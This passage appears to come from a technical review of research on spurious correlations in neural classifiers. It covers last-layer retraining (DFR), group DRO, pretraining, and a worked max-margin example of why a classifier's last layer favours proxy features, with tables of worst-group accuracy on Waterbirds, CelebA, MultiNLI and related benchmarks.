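| Normal, balanced | 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Normal | 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Normal, no minority groups | 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |
| Birds on grey | – | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Once the background is removed, the correlation in the training data hardly matters. The network trained without minority groups gains 56 points and comes within one point of the network trained on birds without backgrounds.

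Any shift in the scores caused by the grey background must have been small, because a large shift toward one answer would have lowered accuracy on the other bird type, and accuracy is about 94% or higher even on the worse type. These predictions come from the original last layer, so that layer already gave the bird some weight in the right direction. The bird and the background contribute almost separately to the score, so removing the background removes the part that was outweighing the bird.

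The network trained on birds alone could not have learned to associate backgrounds with labels, yet its worst-group accuracy on normal images is only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained at 95% agreement. Backgrounds can evidently disrupt a classifier that never learned to use them, so low accuracy on normal images is not enough to show that a network relies on a learned proxy.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the proxy. The results followed nearly the same pattern. When bird and background always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. At 95% agreement, the figures were 77.4% and 93.1%.

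The pretrained network thus relied on whichever feature was the proxy and showed no strong preference for scenery. This makes Waterbirds a fairly mild test, because the background isn't much easier to learn than the bird, and the network may have already learned much of what it needed to recognize birds from ImageNet.

### Easy digits above harder images

A harder test uses the Dominoes datasets, in which each image stacks one picture above another. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the proxy. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Harshay Shah and colleagues had used similar datasets to show that networks can rely completely on the simpler half, but in their experiments the proxy always agreed with the label.

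Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small residual network, from random weights, so the core feature could not have come from earlier training. The digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They measured worst-group accuracy for the original network on complete images, for the original network on images with the top half blacked out, and for a new linear classifier fitted to the frozen representation on group-balanced data. The figures below come from the first version of their paper.

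| Bottom half | Digit agrees with label | Original network | Original network, top half black | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 95% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 7 or 9 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 7 or 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 95% | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| Coat or dress | 99% | 72% | 78% | 94% |
| Coat or dress | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Car or truck | 95% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
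| Car or truck | 99% | 0% | 62% | 81% |
| Car or truck | 100% | 0% | 0% | 62% |

When the 0 or 1 in the top half of the image perfectly predicts the label in the training data and the core feature is a 7 or 9, blacking out the top half leaves worst-group accuracy at 0%, although a new linear classifier trained on the same representation reaches 99%. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the black square is still an input to the network, and it may look more like a 1 than a 0 because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels.

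Suppose the network's score is 1 × core + 5 × proxy, where each feature is normally +1 or −1, and a black square produces a proxy value of −0.5. The score for an image with a black square is then −1.5 or −3.5, so the network predicts the same class for all of these images and gets the other class entirely wrong. Its worst-group accuracy is 0% even though the core feature is encoded perfectly. A new last layer with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the proxy would classify every image correctly.

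High accuracy after the proxy is blanked out, as with the birds on grey, is therefore good evidence that the network represents the core feature, but low accuracy could come from the network's response to the blank. Decoding avoids this problem by using complete images and fitting a new classifier whose weights work whichever digit is on top.

Decoding has a different weakness because the new classifier learns from labelled examples and may build an approximation of the core feature from general information about edges and strokes. To estimate how much such information contributes, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digits 0 and 1 alone, then fitted new last layers on complete Dominoes images, whose bottom halves were absent from the earlier training. They also trained networks on the bottom halves alone to get an approximate upper limit.

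| Bottom half | Features learned from 0 and 1 only | Network trained on bottom halves only |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 100% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | 97% |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | 90% |

Features learned from zeros and ones separate coats from dresses surprisingly well, so the 90% decoding accuracy for clothing with a perfect proxy is no evidence that training on the correlated images taught the network anything about clothing. For cars and trucks, decoding with a perfect proxy largely fails, reaching 62%, about the same as with the digit features. When the proxy is perfect, decoding clearly beats the digit features only for 7 and 9, with 99% against 92.5%.

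The evidence is much stronger when the proxy sometimes fails. With cars and trucks at 99% agreement, the original network gets every image in its worst group wrong, yet the new classifier reaches 81%, about 20 points more than the digit features allow. At 95% agreement, it matches the upper limit of 90%. These networks had no pretraining, so the extra information about vehicles must have come from training on the correlated images. The network learned a useful representation of the core feature from a few exceptions, even when it still misclassified the worst group.

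Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern with colored digits. They grouped the ten digits into five pairs, treated each pair as a class, and gave each class its own usual color. They then trained a small convolutional network, also from scratch, to predict the class.

| Color agrees with label | Standard training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
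| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any correlation between color and digit reached 94.5%. With color-digit agreement of up to 95%, the representation therefore supports classification almost as well as it would without the proxy, while the original network's worst-group accuracy falls by more than half. Even with a perfect proxy, the 77.3% accuracy is well above the 20% or so expected from guessing among five classes. But the experiment doesn't include a comparison with features learned from another task, and the clothing results suggest that general image features could account for part of that accuracy.

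These results are consistent with an imperfect proxy leaving weak training pressure to learn the core feature. High decoding accuracy also indicates that the model at least partly learned that feature rather than only memorizing the exceptions, even if memorization contributed to the wrong answers.

### New last layers on the benchmarks

On the four standard benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new last layer on part of each validation set. The group DRO results come from earlier papers.

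| Dataset | Standard training, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Standard training, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO on three datasets. Average accuracy on those three datasets falls by about four to five points, because identity terms, gender and background help classify the common examples. On MultiNLI, DFR closes about three quarters of the gap.

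Unlike group DRO, DFR needs no group labels for the training set, but it learns from the group-labelled validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses labelled validation groups to infer groups in the training data, is a closer comparison to DFR. It reaches 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments, and neither method is better on all four datasets.

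The classifier could conceivably have learned the core feature from the balanced data without relying on the frozen representation. To test a related possibility, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different numbers of layers from scratch on the balanced validation data.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
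| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

A few hundred Waterbirds images are not enough to train a ResNet-50 from scratch, so the new last layer must depend on information in the frozen layers. The argument is weaker for CelebA, because blond hair is apparently easy enough to recognize that a network trained from scratch on several hundred portraits reaches most of the accuracy of last-layer retraining.

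CelebA is also weaker evidence that the last layer underweighted the core feature relative to the proxy. Seo and Han achieved a comparable gain there just by moving the threshold between the two answers. Balancing the groups also balances the labels, so a large part of DFR's gain could come from a similar shift. Moving the threshold helped much less on Waterbirds, so DFR's gain there is harder to explain without a change in the features' relative weights.

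The quality of a network's representation depends surprisingly little on the accuracy of its original predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of learning rate, penalty, batch size and image augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before they replaced the last layer and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%. A linear classifier could recover nearly the same information about birds from each network, although some had seemed, from their original predictions, to have learned far less than others.

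They also trained the feature extractor on data without the minority groups, then trained a new last layer on a group-balanced subset of the original training data, which included those groups.

| Dataset | Standard training without minority groups | After fitting a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% |

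On Waterbirds, each balanced subset had only 56 images per group, or 224 in total. Retraining the last layer on these images was enough to classify the birds with nearly 90% accuracy, even though the network had learned its representation only from waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

Some proxies were still imperfect after the minority groups were removed. In CelebA, only blond men were removed, so every remaining man in the training set was labeled "not blond". But the set still contained 22,880 blond women and 71,629 non-blond women, who could not be distinguished by gender. The network had to learn about hair to classify them, which makes the 89.0% less remarkable. MultiNLI hardly changes for a similar reason, since few of its pairs contain a negation word.

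CivilComments is a stricter case. All the remaining toxic comments mentioned an identity, and none of the remaining non-toxic ones did, so mentioning an identity predicted the label perfectly. The original classifier's worst-group accuracy fell to 8.4%, but retraining the last layer raised it to 66.5%, a few points below the 70.1% with the full training set. However, the BERT model, like the ResNet-50, had extensive pretraining, which may have supplied the relevant features.

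These comparisons measure how well a complete classifier performs. Izmailov and colleagues use the same procedure to compare representations, by fitting new last layers to networks trained with standard or group-robust methods.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Researchers selected or constructed the proxies in the benchmarks. ImageNet networks also depend on backgrounds and textures in ordinary photographs, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a new last layer could reduce this dependence.

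The background experiments used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, and a version in which each object appears on a randomly chosen background. A last layer fitted to the normal images correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background but only 86% on random backgrounds. This suggests that the frozen network contained enough information to recognize many of the objects it misclassified when the background was misleading.

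Fitting the last layer to images with random backgrounds improved accuracy on those images, on objects against black, and on objects pasted onto paintings. Kirichenko and colleagues also gave each object seven backgrounds, including paintings and solid colors. The prediction stayed the same as for the original photograph in 87.5% of cases with the ordinary last layer and 92.4% with the new one. Adding normal images to the refitting data raised this rate to 93.1% and mostly preserved accuracy on normal photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the gain was small, as we would expect if backgrounds are not the main difficulty there.

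Texture was harder to correct. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had shown that when an image's texture and shape conflict, ImageNet networks often classify it by texture, while people usually classify it by shape. Shape bias measures how often a network's answer matches the shape on these images. To increase it, Geirhos and colleagues made stylized ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which an image-processing method replaces the original textures.

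Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on normal ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on normal images, stylized images or both. The table compares these models with networks whose layers were all trained on the listed data.

| Earlier layers trained on | Last layer trained on | Shape bias | Accuracy on normal ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, original layer | 21.4% | 76.0% |
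| Normal | Normal, refitted | 20.8% | 74.5% |
| Normal | Stylized, refitted | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Normal | Both, refitted | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Both | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Stylized | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Refitting the last layer on normal images leaves shape bias almost unchanged, so the increase with stylized images comes from the data, not from refitting itself. But that increase, from 21.4% to 34.0%, is only about a fifth of the difference between the normal network and the network trained throughout on stylized images. Refitting on stylized images also lowers accuracy on normal ImageNet by 11 points.

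The gain is probably limited because the normal network represents shape less completely, or in a form that is hard to separate from texture with a linear layer. This fits earlier work by Katherine Hermann and colleagues, who could recover shape only partially from ImageNet features. A shortage of refitting data can't explain the limited gain, since stylized ImageNet has 1.2 million images.

However, the stylized network's 81.4% shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that it has far better shape features. Shape bias depends on the relative influence of shape and texture, and a network that never trained on normal textures may have few texture features to compete with shape. Training all layers on both kinds of images gave a shape bias of 34.7%, hardly more than refitting only the last layer did. Training the whole network helped more on ImageNet-C, a set of images with noise, blur and other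 corruptions. Accuracy was 39.8% for the normal network, 40.7% after refitting the last layer on both kinds of images, and 45.7% after training every layer on both.

Kirichenko and colleagues find indirect support for their view in another network from Geirhos and colleagues, which was trained on both kinds of images and then on normal ones alone. Its shape bias is only 20.5%, slightly below that of an ordinary ImageNet network, but it is more accurate on normal and corrupted images and works better as a starting point for outlining objects. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it has better shape features but a last layer that favors texture. Fitting a new last layer to this network would test that directly, but their ResNet-50 refitting experiments use only the network trained on normal ImageNet.

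### What a new last layer cannot recover

A classifier that decodes the core feature may still use the proxy. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applies DFR to medical images and finds that it can improve worst-group accuracy while leaving the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. This could happen if the same entry of the representation responds to both the core feature and the proxy. Any weight on that entry then lets the proxy affect the prediction, unless the new layer can use other entries to cancel the effect.

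Decoding from the final representation can also miss a core feature that the network computes in an earlier layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They fit a classifier to features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Changing only the last layer could not recover a feature discarded in this way.

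## Better features or a better last layer

The core feature can be decoded from a standard network, but another training method might still represent it better. If group DRO learns a better representation of birds, its network should still beat a standard one after both get new last layers. If group DRO mainly finds better weights for features that standard training also learns, the two should score about the same. Izmailov and colleagues made this comparison, using DFR to measure representations rather than to repair a classifier.

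### The same new last layer for every network

They trained networks in four ways: standard training, sampling that balances the classes, sampling that balances the groups, and group DRO. They then replaced each network's last layer with a new one, fitted by the same procedure on the same held-out data. The resulting classifiers differ only in their frozen representations, so a gap in worst-group accuracy reflects a difference in how well a linear classifier can recover the core feature.

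Izmailov and colleagues added two datasets to the four benchmarks. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. Its groups are five world regions, and the test images come from later years than the training images. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to recognize a collapsed lung. The proxy is a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The images in both datasets don't look much like ImageNet photographs, so a network has to learn more of its features from the dataset itself.

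The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO used early stopping.

| Dataset | Standard training, original last layer | Standard training, new last layer | Group DRO, original last layer | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
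| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

After last-layer retraining, group DRO's 22-point advantage on Waterbirds becomes a disadvantage of about one point, and its 47-point advantage on CelebA shrinks to less than two points. The X-ray training set has no group labels, so Izmailov and colleagues could only compare standard training with class balancing, and the difference after retraining was about one point.

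Across all six datasets, no robust method improves on standard training by more than 1 to 2 points once both have new last layers, and some do worse. On CelebA, group-balanced sampling without early stopping is 4 points worse than standard training. The comparison even favors group DRO somewhat, because Izmailov and colleagues searched for its best settings but did not tune standard training for the worst group.

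A new last layer also doesn't improve the best group DRO runs, except on FMOW. The researchers think it helps there because the held-out images come from the same later years as the test images, so the new layer can adapt to what has changed. On the other datasets, group DRO had apparently already produced a last layer about as good as DFR's.

On CivilComments, retraining group DRO's last layer with DFR lowers worst-group accuracy from 80.4% to 77.3%, even though the same features allow 80.4%. DFR therefore gives a lower bound on what a linear classifier can recover, and here the bound is 3 points too low. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR may miss the best linear classifier. The 3-point error is larger than most of the differences they measure, so their results can't reliably rank methods that score close together. But even with the better of its two last layers, group DRO beats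 a standard network with a retrained last layer by at most 1.7 points on any of the five datasets.

This is good evidence for the fourth premise, that changing only the last layer works as well as robustly training the whole network. Izmailov and colleagues go further and conclude that group DRO improves the last layer but not the representation beneath it. Their measurements rule out a large improvement in how well the core feature can be decoded, but could miss other changes. For example, group DRO might remove some information about the background without making the bird easier to decode.

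Research on rare classes had already suggested this. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) compares ways of sampling the training data when some classes have far fewer images than others. Sampling every image with equal probability produced the best representations, and readjusting the last layer afterwards helped. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar applied the idea to groups by freezing a standard network and either retraining its last layer or choosing a separate decision threshold for each value of the proxy. Both corrections were competitive with changing the training itself. With them, larger models could do better on the worst group, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found that large models trained with upweighting did worse than small ones.

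In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained the feature extractor and the last layer separately on 12 datasets, using ordinary or balanced data for each. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with standard training, in percentage points.

| Main problem in the dataset | Balanced data for the feature extractor | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
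| A proxy predicts the label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some classes are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attribute values are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some attribute values are missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For datasets with a strong proxy, the result agrees with Izmailov and colleagues. For datasets where some attribute values are merely rare, only better features helped, and only slightly. Yang and colleagues put MultiNLI, which has a mild proxy, in this second group. MultiNLI was also where DFR fell furthest behind group DRO in the original DFR experiments, by 3 points. The fourth premise may therefore hold better for strong proxies than for mild ones.

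### What regularization changes

Izmailov and colleagues' results suggest that regularization matters mostly for the last layer. This could explain why group DRO needs strong regularization even if standard training already produces good features. The table shows worst-group accuracy for group DRO with and without early stopping.

| Dataset | Original last layer, full training | Original last layer, early stopping | New last layer, full training | New last layer, early stopping |
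|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.5% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| CivilComments | 70.6% | 80.4% | 80.2% | 77.3% |

Early stopping adds 10 to 24 points with the original last layer, but with a new one it changes the result by at most 3 points, and the change is negative on CivilComments. Late in training, the last layer apparently gives more weight to the proxy, while the representation keeps most of its information about the core feature.

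Long training can still somewhat damage the representation. On CelebA with group-balanced sampling, accuracy with a new last layer was 89.8% with early stopping and 85.4% after full training. With standard training, however, five passes through the data were enough for nearly the best decoding accuracy on every dataset, and further training made little difference.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also affected accuracy differently before and after last-layer retraining. On CelebA, standard training without this penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best penalty, and the highest afterwards. FMOW was the only dataset where some penalty seemed to help the network learn better features. But the penalties in these image experiments went no higher than 0.01, while Sagawa and colleagues used 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds. The experiments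 therefore provide little evidence about how such strong penalties affect a standard network's features.

For BERT on MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues tried a much wider range. The last column below gives the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier trained to predict the proxy (whether a negation word is present) from the representation.

| Penalty | Original last layer | New last layer | Negation word decoded |
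|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |
| 30 | 15.2% | 28.9% | 59.3% |

A penalty of 1 makes the core feature slightly easier to decode, although it lowers the original network's accuracy. With a penalty of 3, the core feature is harder to decode than with no penalty, but the negation word is easier to decode. A penalty that limits what the network can represent may make it lose the more difficult feature first.

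Group DRO's need for regularization is compatible with this. Group DRO can lose much of its effect once the network fits every training example, and regularization prevents that. DFR fits its last layer to held-out examples, which the network has not memorized, so only the new layer needs regularization.

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, combine the two methods by applying group DRO only to the last layer, using a separate part of the data. They find that group DRO then depends less on the model's capacity, as we would expect if the problem comes from fitting the last layer to examples the network has already memorized.

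### What pretraining supplies

The second premise was that training on the correlated data put the core feature into the representation, or at least kept it there. But all the networks in the method comparison started from pretrained weights. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted new last layers to networks that had never trained on the target data, to find out how much the pretrained weights contribute.

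A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a new last layer, and 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt Large, a larger network, reached 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. It was pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, which include many of the bird species in Waterbirds.

So on Waterbirds, most of the core feature came from pretraining. Training on the correlated images preserved it and improved it a little. That supports the weak form of the second premise, but not the claim that the network learned to recognize birds from those images. Randomly initialized networks did poorly on Waterbirds even with new last layers, which suggests that the 4,795 training images aren't enough to learn a good representation without pretraining.

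This weakens some of the earlier evidence. A network trained on Waterbirds without the minority groups reached 89.9% with a new last layer, but an ImageNet network gets within two points of that with no Waterbirds training. The comparison between standard training and group DRO is also less informative, because both started from a representation that was already good enough for 88%. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning.

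On their other datasets, training on the target data improved decoding for every model they tried. The improvement on CelebA can be small, though. A large ConvNeXt reached 88.3% without CelebA training, while the best network trained on it reached 92.2%. Random initialization also hurt less on CelebA than on Waterbirds or FMOW.

The evidence from MultiNLI is much stronger. The table again uses worst-group accuracy to show how well linear classifiers recovered the core feature and the negation word before and after training. DeBERTa is a newer language model of the same general type as BERT.

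| Model | Core feature, before | Core feature, after | Gain in points | Negation word, before | Negation word, after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% | 36.4 | 69.9% | 83.6% | 13.7 |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% | 42.2 | 57.6% | 81.0% | 23.4 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% | 23.8 | 77.0% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% | 23.0 | 66.4% | 68.3% | 1.9 |

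Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so the two BERT models start barely above chance. Training on the correlated data adds 36 points for one and 42 for the other. The core feature became decodable during standard training, even though the negation word also became easier to decode.

Pretraining was still necessary. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base on MultiNLI from random weights, a linear classifier could decode the core feature with only 45.4% accuracy, but it could decode the negation word with 94.9% accuracy. The network had learned to detect the word but had learned little about how the sentences relate. Pretraining apparently gave BERT general knowledge of language that made the core feature learnable, and training on MultiNLI put that knowledge in a form a linear classifier could use.

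MultiNLI is also a better dataset for comparing training methods. A linear classifier gets only 37.4% using BERT-Base's features from before training, so a method that learns better features could raise that score substantially. Yet after last-layer retraining, group DRO's network is less than one point ahead of the standard one.

The evidence from satellite images and X-rays is harder to apply to proxies. FMOW groups its satellite images by region regardless of label, and the goal is to do well in rare regions, not to ignore the region. In the X-ray data, no healthy patient has a chest drain, so nobody could build a balanced set in which the drain carries no information about the label. Izmailov and colleagues instead fitted the new last layer to all the X-ray validation data, and found that the new layer often did little better than the original.

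That leaves MultiNLI, whose proxy is mild, and the earlier experiments on colored digits and Dominoes images. Those image experiments used a strong proxy and networks without pretraining, but the images were much simpler than photographs of birds.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) provide another useful control in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on images from several domains, which can differ in style. They then froze the features and fitted a last layer with the help of labelled examples from a new domain. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods, which had no such examples. It was usually close to the accuracy from training the whole network on all the domains, although in a few cases it was about 5 points lower.

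The same procedure did not reliably work on features from pretraining alone, so the new last layer depended on something that fine-tuning had added. This supports the second premise outside the usual benchmarks. However, the experiment concerns changes of domain, and Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't single out a proxy or measure whether the network relied on one.

### Training that does change features

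Some researchers credit group DRO with better features. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* that it usually beats standard training because it promotes features that work equally well in every group. Delzer and Bender similarly reason that a strategy should have to rely on causal features to work for all the groups, but they add that a large network can avoid this by overfitting the minority examples.

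The disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what counts as a good feature. Zhou and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which every combination of label and proxy is equally common. They define robust features as the most compact summary of the input that keeps everything useful for predicting the label in that dataset. A representation that encodes both the bird and the background would not meet this definition, because the background doesn't help predict the label in that dataset, but it could score perfectly on DFR. Group DRO could therefore make features more robust by this definition without making the bird easier to decode.

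But their opening illustration doesn't show that this happens, because it applies group DRO to a linear classifier with two given input features, where the method can change only the weights. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion in a theoretical analysis. In that analysis, standard training learns both core and proxy features, and objectives designed for robustness rarely add new ones, so the features from earlier standard training limit what robust training can achieve.

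The choice of network and pretraining affects features much more than group DRO does. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and found that those with higher average accuracy tended to do better on the worst group after retraining. With a new last layer, a ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2%, compared with 91.1% for the standard ResNet-50. On MultiNLI, replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Large added 11 points.

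Data augmentation, which alters the training images, can also change the features, sometimes for the worse. On FMOW, training on blends of two images lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 30%, as measured after last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes these detailed satellite images too hard to learn from.

The optimization method can also matter. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, studied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At every step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 networks with and without SAM and fitted linear classifiers to data in which the two features were uncorrelated.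 The table gives average error rates.

| Feature | Standard optimizer | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, bird (core) | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds, background (proxy) | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CelebA, hair color (core) | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA, gender (proxy) | 20.9% | 15.1% |

SAM made both the core features and the proxies easier to decode. It seems to help a network learn more of the available features, whether or not they are the intended ones. The gain for birds is somewhat uncertain because the standard optimizer's error had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs.

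To explain the effect, Springer and colleagues consider a network with an easy feature $\phi_e$, a hard feature $\phi_h$ and last-layer weights $v_e$ and $v_h$. With the logistic loss, the update to the earlier layers from an example with label y is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y(v_e\phi_e+v_h\phi_h)}}\,\left(v_e\nabla\phi_e+v_h\nabla\phi_h\right).$$

The fraction is small when the network already classifies the example confidently, so training does little to improve the hard feature if the easy one is enough for that confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $v_e=5$, $v_h=1$, $y=\phi_e=1$ and $\phi_h=-0.2$, so the hard feature points to the wrong class. The fraction is then 0.008. If SAM's temporary change lowers $v_e$ to 3, the fraction rises to 0.057, and the hard feature's gradient from this example becomes about seven times as large. The easy feature's gradient grows by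 a smaller factor, because it is multiplied by 3 instead of 5.

Learning rates may work in a related way. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that high learning rates made networks more accurate when the proxy no longer predicted the label. Individual units also responded more selectively to one class, and the classes lay further apart in the representation. Barsbey and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that attempts to remove a proxy's influence hardly change representations.

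They trace the effect to confident mistakes. High learning rates make a network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the proxy, so the loss itself in effect upweights the minority. Suppose the network gives a score of k toward the label that the proxy predicts. The logistic loss is then $\log(1+e^{-k})$ on a majority example and $\log(1+e^{k})$ on a minority example. If 2.5% of the examples are in the minority, they contribute about 10% of the total loss when k = 1 and 95% when k = 5.

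These measurements are not directly comparable with DFR, because units can become more selective without making the class easier for a linear classifier to recover. If implicit upweighting improves features, we might expect explicit upweighting to improve them too, but Izmailov and colleagues mostly didn't find this. Pretraining could be one reason for the difference. Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks from scratch, so there was more left to learn, but Springer and colleagues saw gains in pretrained networks too.

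In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) argue that standard training learns core features well only when they are less noisy than the proxy. Their method freezes certain salient features, then trains the remaining ones in the standard way. It improved accuracy by 4.5% on two common benchmarks when the noise was large.

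## Why the last layer favours the proxy

A network can represent the bird well and still classify many images by their background, because the usual training rewards high scores with small weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect. This could explain the third premise, that the original last layer gives the core feature too little weight. The explanation relies on theorems about linear classifiers on fixed features, so it also needs measurements showing that trained networks behave this way.

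### An example with two features

Suppose the representation has two entries, a core feature that is +1 or −1 and a proxy that is +5 or −5. On every training example, both have the same sign as the label. If their weights are $w_c$ and $w_p$, every training example has the signed score $w_c+5w_p$. Long training leads toward the maximum-margin solution, here given by the smallest weights with a signed score of at least 1:

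$$\min\; w_c^2+w_p^2\quad\text{with}\quad w_c+5w_p\ge 1.$$

The solution is $w_c=1/26$ and $w_p=5/26$. The proxy has five times the weight and five times the value, so it contributes 25/26 of the score and the core feature only 1/26. The weight vector has squared length 1/26. A classifier that used only the core feature would need a weight of 1, which would make the squared length 26 times as large.

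If the proxy is flipped on a new example, the signed score is 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26. The classifier misclassifies every such example, even though the representation contains the core feature without any noise.

If the training data also includes examples in which the proxy disagrees with the label, their signed score, $w_c-5w_p$, must be at least 1 too. Adding this condition to the earlier one gives $w_c\ge 1$, so the smallest possible weights are (1, 0), and the classifier ignores the proxy. The new examples change the fitted weights but leave the representation as it was.

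### Fitting the exceptions with noise

In this example, a single exception is enough to remove the proxy's weight. But Waterbirds has 240 exceptions in its training set, and a model trained the standard way still relies on the background. One reason may be that a real representation has many more than two entries, and the last layer can use the extra entries to classify the exceptions correctly one by one.

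To see how, give each training exception a noise entry of its own, with a value of 20 for that example and 0 for all others. With k exceptions, the smallest weights that give every training example a signed score of at least 1 make the core feature contribute

$$c=\frac{A}{1+A},\qquad A=\frac{1}{25}+\frac{4k}{20^2}.$$

The proxy contributes 1 − c when it agrees with the label and −(1 − c) when it doesn't. For the training exceptions, the noise entries make up the difference. New exceptions have no such entries, so their signed score is 2c − 1.

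| Exceptions in training | Core contribution | Proxy contribution when it agrees | Signed score, training exceptions | Signed score, new exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.82 |

The training error is zero in every row. When there are few exceptions, memorizing them takes less weight than using the core feature. Each additional exception needs another noise weight, while one weight on the core feature corrects them all, so with enough exceptions, using the core feature takes less weight.

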